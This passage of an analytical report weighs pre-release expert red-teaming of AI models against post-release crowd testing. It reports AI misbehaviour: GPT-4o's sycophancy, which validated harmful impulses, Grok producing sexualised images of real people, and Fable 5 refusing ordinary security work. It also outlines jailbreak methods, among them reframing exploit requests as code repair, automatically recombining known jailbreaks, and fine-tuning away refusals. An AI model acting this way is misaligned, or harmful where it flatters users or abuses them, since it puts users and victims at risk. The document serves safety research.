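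Anthropic changed the system between the bounty and the demo, so comparing them doesn't establish that an open crowd found what an invited one had missed. The prototype used in the bounty refused so many harmless requests that it might have been impractical as a product, and a filter that blocks more is usually harder to get round. The updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%. The demo also had eight questions instead of ten, and participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer counted, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic left the filters unrepaired all week, although in a live product it could have investigated users who kept setting them off. On the third day it added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000.

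Luck could also explain the difference. The two crowds spent about 6,700 hours in total, 3,700 of them on the demo, and found one universal jailbreak. If the two systems were equally hard to break and universal jailbreaks turned up at random in proportion to the hours spent, there was a 55% chance that the one found would be in the demo. If the borderline case counts as a second success, the chance that both would be in the demo is about 30%.

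Both tests took place before Anthropic used the filters in its products. The company had several hundred strangers attack the design, and learned of a universal jailbreak, while it could still change the design. So even if the demo shows the strength of an open crowd, it gives no reason to wait for release before using one. However, the underlying model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was not new, and a developer may be less willing to show a crowd a model it has not yet announced.

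In 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe that needs little computation monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to stronger classifiers, which examine both sides of the exchange. The system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the original. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

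That result is only weak evidence that the successor is harder to break than the demo system. If it were just as easy to break, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 1,700 hours of testing would still find none 63% of the time. Better evidence of improvement is that reading both sides of the conversation together cut the number of successful attempts by more than half.

### Fable 5 before its launch

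By June 2026, Anthropic had found a way to let a crowd attack new safeguards without giving it the new model. It put a near copy of Fable 5's hacking safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and opened a public contest with Gray Swan, which hosts such competitions. Almost all of the 1,000 hours of bounty testing that Anthropic advertised at launch seem to have been on this substitute. Verified participants in a smaller private contest and some of the selected evaluators had access to Fable 5 itself.

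Most of these testers worked from a set of realistic hacking tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card:

| Who tested | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
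| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, then for some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method, about five more on another | Exploited a vulnerability in the Firefox browser and completed some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | None |

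Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the institute's red-teamers got much further per hour of work than the public did. The public's two successes were both on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. Within hours, the red-teamers had a method that got the model to answer questions about offensive hacking, including how to discover and exploit vulnerabilities. In two more days, they got the model to take several steps of some automated attacks, though they could not yet make it complete a long attack reliably.

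The comparison is somewhat unfair to the contestants. The institute's quick success was with single questions, while the contest required complete tasks. Contestants had to work through a fixed interface, so they could not automate their attacks at scale, and they could not go back a step after the classifiers blocked them. The institute may also have known the defences better. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received non-public versions of its systems and data about its classifiers. The institute warned that the time it took does not measure the strength of the safeguards, because it was still adapting its methods to long automated tasks.

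Being selected doesn't guarantee success either. 10a Labs made no progress in its 20 hours, and another contracted firm, ALICE, could not get the model to complete any of the tasks. The institute probably did well because of its particular people and their experience, which a developer doesn't get just by contracting an outside tester.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of an older model. It could take up to 400 turns on each short task and restart whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under that model's normal safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5.

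### Fable 5 in public hands

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, and users soon found that it blocked too much. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes a head of research at IBM who complained that the model would not even read a blog post about a subject close to hacking. Another security veteran found that a request to write secure code set off the safeguards. Anthropic had predicted such false alarms, but people doing their ordinary work are well placed to show where they occur.

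A well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator then announced that he had "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information available elsewhere. The company believed he had talked the model out of some refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. Anthropic also searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had received truly dangerous help. Only Anthropic could run that search, so outsiders could not check the result.

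Researchers at Amazon wrote the report that led to the shutdown. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted, for security problems. It refused. When they asked it to repair the code instead, it did, and through several manual steps they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that such demonstrations were the main worry.

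Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The export control order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By about ten that night, Anthropic had cut off every user.

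Over the next two weeks the company trained the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. CAISI tested the classifier before the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### How serious was the Amazon finding?

Most of the technical evidence suggests that the flaw Amazon's researchers exposed within three days of launch was minor. A grave flaw would have been a striking result for testing after release, because thousands of hours of earlier testing by selected evaluators and others would have missed it.

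Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Moussouris also thought that the researchers had only shown the model doing normal defensive work. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), though the company did choose her to review the report. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Their signatures are weaker evidence than the number suggests, because Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

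One official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the standard set by Mythos. On this view, what the researchers got out of Fable 5 matters less than what the model could do without its safeguards. If simple rewording gets past one layer of protection on an exceptionally capable model, a cleverer attacker might get past the rest. A source familiar with the government's thinking also said that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

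Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak was minor and worked on requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Later tests seem to support the company. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government's public statement was less specific, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick writing only that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, the Miami Herald reported. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the controls had more to do with the administration's hostility to Anthropic than with security, according to CyberScoop. The shutdown is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

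Moussouris had argued that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She was partly right, because the new classifier stops the technique but also interrupts more routine coding and debugging. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic decided to allow at least some searching for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what Amazon's researchers had done.

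The system card published at launch had already reported that the UK institute, one of the selected evaluators, could get answers about discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Amazon's wording may have been new, but Anthropic knew before release that the model could be made to answer questions on this subject. It released the model because it judged the remaining risk acceptable. An independent test before release can inform a developer's judgement about risk without changing it.

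Amazon is also better counted as a selected tester working after release than as an ordinary outsider. It belongs to Project Glasswing, is a major investor in Anthropic, and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Moussouris writes that its researchers gave the same requests to Mythos. Still, the Fable 5 part of the experiment seems to have required only a customer's account, so a hobbyist might have found the same thing. But Amazon's chief executive telephoned the White House, which a hobbyist could not have arranged, whereas Pliny the Liberator's more dramatic claims got a rebuttal from a spokesperson.

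### A scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four questions:

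- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

If a jailbreak takes an attacker no further than available tools would, scoring stops and it rates CJS-0, however easy and well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the CJS-0 rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, because no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

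On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would presumably rate zero too. The scale seems a sensible way to judge the harm one jailbreak can do, but it makes a developer's rating depend on its competitors. If other companies release capable models with weak safeguards, every jailbreak of a well-guarded model rates as less severe, even though the total danger has grown. The company being tested also has an obvious interest in a low score. The scale would be more useful for comparing testers if an independent rater applied it to everything both groups found, without knowing who found what.

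### The UK institute's record

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by late 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. It could use them to get forbidden information nearly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The public contests, by contrast, might give the impression that finding a universal jailbreak takes hundreds of people.

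Breaking safeguards is getting harder. The institute tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later one took them more than 7 hours and a new technique, roughly a 40-fold increase in effort. The institute credits investment in safeguards for the progress, which was much smaller outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, puts the time needed at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

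The institute then tested the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. It developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and the jailbreak worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including in long automated tasks, The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* report. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The institute had made only partial progress on Fable 5 after more than two days.

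The crowd spent 3,700 hours on Anthropic's demo and the institute's experts needed 7 on their harder system, but that ratio of about 500 to 1 does not measure how much more effective experts are than amateurs. The institute did not name the two systems it tested, and nobody has shown that either was as well defended as the demo. Definitions of a universal jailbreak also vary, since Anthropic's contests required one method to work on every question and the institute requires success across a range of requests. Still, the average demo participant spent about 11 hours, longer than the institute's experts needed, and nearly all of them failed to find a universal jailbreak. Unless the demo was much better defended, skill and experience must matter a great deal.

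Skilled testers can also work without any agreement with the developer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into basic parts, built software that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, and estimated how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

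Developing an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

This is good evidence for outside testing after release, though it came from a small expert team, not a crowd. FAR.AI treated every developer alike, including any that might never have invited it, and published a comparison that no single company could have made about its rivals. But some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes, so a competent evaluator could almost certainly have found the weaknesses before release if the developer had asked one to look.

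FAR.AI's software sent roughly as many prompts as the 339 people in Anthropic's demo. OpenAI has gone much further, using over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Volume used to be the main thing that only a crowd could provide, but developers can now buy it before launch for any attack that a machine can invent and grade.

### What experts borrow from crowds

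Selected evaluators can use attacks that a crowd has found. In 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition to make AI agents (models that act through tools) carry out malicious requests. The UK AI Security Institute, which published the research jointly with Gray Swan, took a selection of the crowd's attacks and compared how often they worked on different models. It found that more capable models were hardly any safer. A model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained less than 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). A few experts who spend many hours on each system would have trouble collecting a broad enough range of attacks for such a comparison.

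The competition shows that a crowd can supply attacks on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that crowds find more than experts do, because the result depended on both the crowd's attacks and the institute's analysis. Expert testers have also used public techniques in other tests. The institute broke its easier system in 10 minutes because the technique was already public. One of Anthropic's unnamed partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 before launch, and none worked. FAR.AI collected some of its attacks from public forums.

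So outsiders who attack this year's models also improve the tests that selected evaluators run on next year's models before release. If companies banned or sued people who publish jailbreaks, testing before release would probably get worse too. Crowd results also depend on earlier expert tests. In Anthropic's 2026 contest, the crowd attacked safeguards that the company had already strengthened with the help of such tests, so it couldn't find the flaws the company had already fixed.

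### More flaws, and graver ones?

The cases give little support to the idea that outside testers find more universal jailbreaks. The contests produced one clear success in nearly 8,000 hours, while the UK institute found at least one in every system up to GPT-5.5. Outsiders probably do find more flaws of all kinds, including needless refusals and minor lapses like the one Amazon reported. They are also likely to keep finding new wordings for years after an evaluator's contract ends. But these cases include no count of all the flaws each group found in the same model, so this is a judgement based on theory and a few examples.

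The evidence gives less support to the premise that outsiders find the gravest flaws. The most serious results on Fable 5 came from the UK institute and Trajectory Labs before launch. Nothing people reported by the end of June gave an attacker much that weaker models could not. This may be partly because a criminal or an intelligence service that found a universal jailbreak would have good reason to keep it secret. The public also had only three days, which is very little time to find such flaws. The 2025 demo is the only real success an open crowd has had in finding a grave flaw, and it took place before the developer used the safeguards in its products.

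A fair experiment would give both groups the same model, safeguards, tasks and tools, including the ability to automate attacks and retry after a block. It would record hours and money spent, and pay both groups equally for a given result. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of who does the testing, it would also have to include some crowds and some contracted teams working before release, and some of each working after.

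Universal jailbreaks would probably be too rare to serve as the only measure. Suppose a crowd finds one every 3,700 hours, as in the demo, and selected evaluators find them twice as fast. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 70 universal jailbreaks in total and more than 80,000 hours of work from each group. If the evaluators are a hundred times as fast, a much smaller trial would be enough. To detect smaller differences, the organisers would also have to count lesser jailbreaks and have independent judges grade them by severity.

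eWeek reported that the UK institute had no access to Fable 5.1 before its release. If the institute tests the model now, the same team will have examined one version of Fable before release and the next version after release. This could provide a rougher, unplanned comparison in which the timing changes but the testers stay the same. The models and their safeguards also differ, so the result could not settle much.

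## Harm between release and repair

Outside testing after release can replace early access only if developers repair the flaws testers find before people do much harm with them. This is the third premise of the argument for replacement, and whether it holds depends on how long the exposure period lasts.

### Four delays and a formula

The exposure period has four parts. Someone has to discover the flaw, report it and get the developer to accept that it is a problem, and then the developer has to repair it. A large crowd can shorten the time to discovery but has less influence on the rest. A simple formula shows how much the rest matters:

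expected harm = uses per day × share of harmful uses × harm per case × days of exposure

Suppose people use a hosted model 10 million times a day, and a flaw makes one use in a million harmful, or 10 a day. If testers discover the flaw after 5 days and the developer repairs it 10 days later, 150 harmful uses will have occurred. Halving the time to discovery would prevent 25 of them, while halving the time to repair would prevent 50.

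The formula is much less useful when a single case would be a catastrophe. Suppose that on each day after release there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will use a flaw to kill 100,000 people. Over 15 days the expected number of deaths is about 1,500, but the actual number would be either zero or 100,000.

When a flaw causes many small harms, the first few can alert the developer in time to prevent the others. A catastrophe does all its harm at once, so repairing the flaw afterwards prevents none of it. A good record isn't very reassuring. If each release carried a 1.5% risk of disaster, a developer could launch 40 models and still have a 55% chance of never causing one, so its staff might sincerely believe that they always repair flaws in time.

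The risk is also uneven across the days between release and repair. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can be ready on launch day, and if they get usable instructions then, they will still have them after the model is repaired. Cutting the exposure period from 15 days to 5 might therefore reduce the risk by much less than two thirds.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the problem as sycophancy, or trying too hard to please. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

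OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and its own monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users were exposed to the update for about five days.

Five days is still a long time when, according to OpenAI, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update had harmed one in 100,000 of them, it would have harmed up to 5,000 people. OpenAI did not say how many people were harmed, but some of the examples were worrying. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

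OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, a trial that gives some users the new version and others the old. But some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' vague doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

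The flaw itself may have improved those numbers. OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests use the same kind of rating, so testing on a small sample of users may have helped to hide the problem until a much larger group exposed it.

An independent evaluator with a test for sycophancy could plausibly have caught this, since the change was large enough for ordinary users to notice within days. A poor score would also have been harder to overrule than a subjective impression. But OpenAI probably wouldn't have let an outsider test the update, because it used external red-teamers for frontier models and risky new features, and it considered this update too subtle even to announce. Afterwards it promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, and it planned an optional "alpha"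 phase in which interested users would sometimes try a model before launch.

### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can publicly ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo. X began offering a feature for editing photos of real people on December 29, 2025, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

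Several outside groups examined what the images showed. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images, mostly from the last week of December, and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them and people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. Conger and colleagues used AI models to sort 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

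The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images generated by Grok. It classified about 65% as sexualised, using a definition that included people in underwear or swimwear, and found 101 sexualised images of children. From this it estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. Because the figure for children is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

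Discovery took almost no time because the images were public. On December 31, the detection company Copyleaks was already finding about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. By January 3, a post from Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised an urgent fix, according to Fatimah (2026), *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*.

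The repair took longer. On January 8 X limited image generation to paying users. Futurism noted that those users could still generate images that undressed people. On January 14 X added restrictions meant to stop the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. That was 16 days after the feature appeared and at least 11 after the post. The New York Times estimate averages 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so about a million may have been produced in the five days between January 3 and the first restriction.

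Even then the repair was partial. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images on X showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10% by mid-January, but Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit images. Images also stay in circulation after a developer fixes the model. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on January 15. Counting only the days until repair therefore underestimates this kind of harm.

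A tester would hardly have needed expertise to find the problem before release. In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used Grok's new video tool, without asking it to undress the singer. Fifteen consumer, privacy and children's groups then wrote to US regulators in Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025). They noted that the tool's "spicy" option did not yet work on users' own photos of real people, and warned that lifting that limit "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

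Independent testers with early access would almost certainly have said the same, but early findings are of little use when the developer won't act on them and nobody else can stop the launch. There is little reason to think xAI would have listened. X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could produce illegal sexual images, according to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had produced under EU law.

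Outside testing after release has the same weakness, though the outsiders' findings were public. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, two days before X's fuller restrictions. Other governments were also investigating, and victims were complaining loudly, so it is hard to tell whose pressure led X to act. The legal process has been far slower than the technical repair. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed its scope, according to Digital Policy Alert. A platform can also obstruct outside researchers. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into such images.

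### Harm that builds slowly

Anyone could see Grok's images, and many users could easily tell that GPT-4o was flattering them. Lawsuits against OpenAI describe harm that was much harder to notice because it built up over months of private conversation.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that their son confided in ChatGPT for months, and that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. The parents also allege that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into a week, and that the company's own systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, over suicides and over delusions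 that the plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other US states sued in October. Tech Policy Press reported that month, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, that the eight states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, and that it assisted in suicides or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users.

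If the allegations are true, the harm took a long time to discover. GPT-4o had been on the market for 15 months when the first of these suits was filed. Such harm is hard to detect partly because some people in any large group die by suicide. The worldwide rate is about nine in 100,000 each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the rate by 1%, 450 more people would die each year, but nobody could identify them by looking at individual cases. For the same reason, a handful of tragic cases can't show that chatbots have raised the rate.

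Outside testers are poorly placed to find this kind of harm. Someone whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion is unlikely to report it as a flaw, and the developer can read the conversation but outsiders can't. If the claim about the 377 flagged messages is correct, OpenAI's monitoring had detected signs of danger before any outsider knew about them, but OpenAI didn't respond adequately.

Independent access before release might have caught some of this harm. OpenAI already tested how its models answered questions about suicide, but in August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Evaluators can measure whether safeguards weaken in simulated long conversations, but not what months of such conversations do to a vulnerable person. They might not have thought to run such simulations in 2024, since OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had seen much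 less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier. OpenAI's later decision on sycophancy suggests that it would have needed a clear measurement, and perhaps more than one, before acting.

### Does publishing a flaw reduce harm?

Outside testers often publish the flaws they find, so attackers learn about them as well as the developer. In the invented example, suppose news of the flaw gets out on the fifth day and makes harmful use ten times as common. There would then be 1,000 cases in the ten days before the repair, instead of 100. Users can also spread ways to misuse a model without any researcher's help. The Guardian reported that X users were coaching one another on how to word requests to Grok.

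The security engineer Eric Rescorla made the best-known case against finding and publishing flaws, in a workshop paper of 2004 that became a journal article in 2005. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asks what a well-meaning researcher should do after discovering a flaw in widely used software. If the researcher discloses it, the software company issues a patch, but attackers learn about the flaw too, and many users take months to install the patch. Call the cost of the resulting attacks *C*ₚᵤᵦ. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks at all. Harm follows only if an attacker discovers the same flaw independently, which has some probability *p*. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, costing *C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ, and then the public attacks as well. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

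*p*(*C*ₚᵣᵢᵥ + *C*ₚᵤᵦ) > *C*ₚᵤᵦ.

For example, if secret attacks would do a fifth as much damage as public ones, *p* must be above 83%. Rescorla thought *p* was usually far lower. He studied how quickly people had found flaws in existing software and could not rule out that the rate stayed constant over time, as it would if the supply of flaws were almost endless. In that case, two people would seldom find the same flaw. Even on his most favourable assumptions, he saw no good evidence that finding and disclosing flaws was worth the effort, though he didn't claim to have proved it useless.

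Critics disputed the value of *p*. Simon (2004) replied on a cryptography mailing list that, in his long experience, different people do find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment then examined 182 flaws for which Microsoft had credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004. At least two people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.69%, before Microsoft released a patch. Microsoft patched those 14 flaws 43 to 758 days after they were first reported.

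This shows that rediscovery is not negligible, but it doesn't by itself defeat Rescorla's argument. If *p* were only 7.69%, disclosure would be worthwhile only where secret attacks did 12 times as much damage as public ones. The true value is probably higher, because Ozment could count only people who told Microsoft before the patch. Later work also weakened the idea of an endless supply of vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* found strong statistical evidence of a decline in vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system. Shi, Zou and colleagues' *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* found that both OpenBSD and the Firefox browser became less vulnerable as they aged.

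AI is now changing *p* as well. The 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that a shortage of skilled labour used to limit how thoroughly people searched for software flaws, and that AI is removing this limit. If many people can search the same code thoroughly, an attacker is more likely to find a flaw that a researcher has found but not disclosed. The essay predicts that this will eventually favour defenders, but that 2026 and 2027 will be difficult because patches still reach users slowly.

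For hosted AI models, a footnote in Rescorla's paper may matter more than the main argument. In it, he conceded that his calculation changes if a company can fix flaws without disclosing them. The developer of a hosted model can do that because users have no patch to install. A private report followed by a quick repair gives attackers very little to exploit. His objection remains much stronger for models that people have downloaded, since the developer cannot withdraw those copies.

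A developer can ignore a private report. Ozment describes research by Arora and colleagues, who found that immediate publication made software companies patch flaws faster and more often, but also led to more attacks. Their model supports a compromise in which a coordinator threatens to publish after a deadline. One such coordinator, CERT/CC, normally gave companies 45 days. A deadline makes sense for a flaw like Grok's, which the people misusing it already knew about, but publishing a jailbreak that gives real help with biological weapons would be reckless if the developer still had no repair when the deadline passed.

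Testing before release avoids much of this dilemma. Attackers can't exploit a flaw in a model they can't reach, so evaluators have time to explain it and the developer has time to fix it. Both still have to be careful about sharing the details, because the same jailbreak may work on models already released.

### When a late repair is good enough

A defender of the third premise can fairly point out that most AI flaws do not cause catastrophes or deaths. Most are more like the needless refusals that users found in Fable 5. The harm is small, the person affected notices at once, and the developer can easily reverse it. The GPT-4o episode partly fits this description, since OpenAI restored the old model within a week.

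Delaying release also withholds the new model's benefits. In the invented example, a 15-day delay would prevent 150 harmful cases but also 150 million uses, or a million uses for each case. If the new model saves people just one minute per use compared with the old one, the delay is worthwhile only if each case does as much harm as wasting a million minutes, or about 16,700 hours, of people's time. A silly answer or a wrongly refused request does far less harm than that.

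This is a good argument for releasing a model despite minor flaws and letting the public find most of them. It is a weaker argument against early access, because nobody knows before testing a model whether its flaws are minor. The GPT-4o update looked like a small change, but OpenAI concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Early access also need not cause the delay the example implies, if evaluators can work while the developer finishes its own preparations.

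## Open-weight models cannot be recalled

The fourth premise of the argument for replacement is that a developer can repair or withdraw what it has released. This is false for open-weight models, though mostly true for hosted ones. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o, and Anthropic could cut off every Fable 5 user within hours, because those models ran on servers the companies controlled.

A developer can't make people who have downloaded a model's weights switch to a corrected version. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can pass copies on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. The developer also loses the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a hosted model, since these work only when it controls access to the model. Refusal training stays in the weights, but people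 who have them can often undo it easily with further training.

A corrected version still helps people who want one. If an open-weight model gives bad medical advice, a hospital that uses it will probably install the update, and may fix the fault itself without waiting for the developer. But when a flaw helps criminals, the people who most want to exploit it have the least reason to update. Suppose a million people download a model and 990,000 of them switch to the corrected version. If the other 10,000 include everyone who meant to misuse the model, the correction prevents no misuse and does not end the exposure period.

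### Testing the worst version

An evaluator can test a hosted model as customers will get it, with its safeguards in place. The same test reveals much less about an open-weight model, because a malicious user can remove the safeguards and may also train the model to be better at a harmful task. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how dangerous the model could become after someone else modifies it.

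OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result. For biology, they gave the model access to a web browser and trained it on tasks they had collected related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they had it practise on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

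OpenAI tested whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the threshold for biological and chemical risk or for hacking, even with OpenAI's own training tools. The fine-tuned versions also did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the threshold.

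OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with open models. Another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

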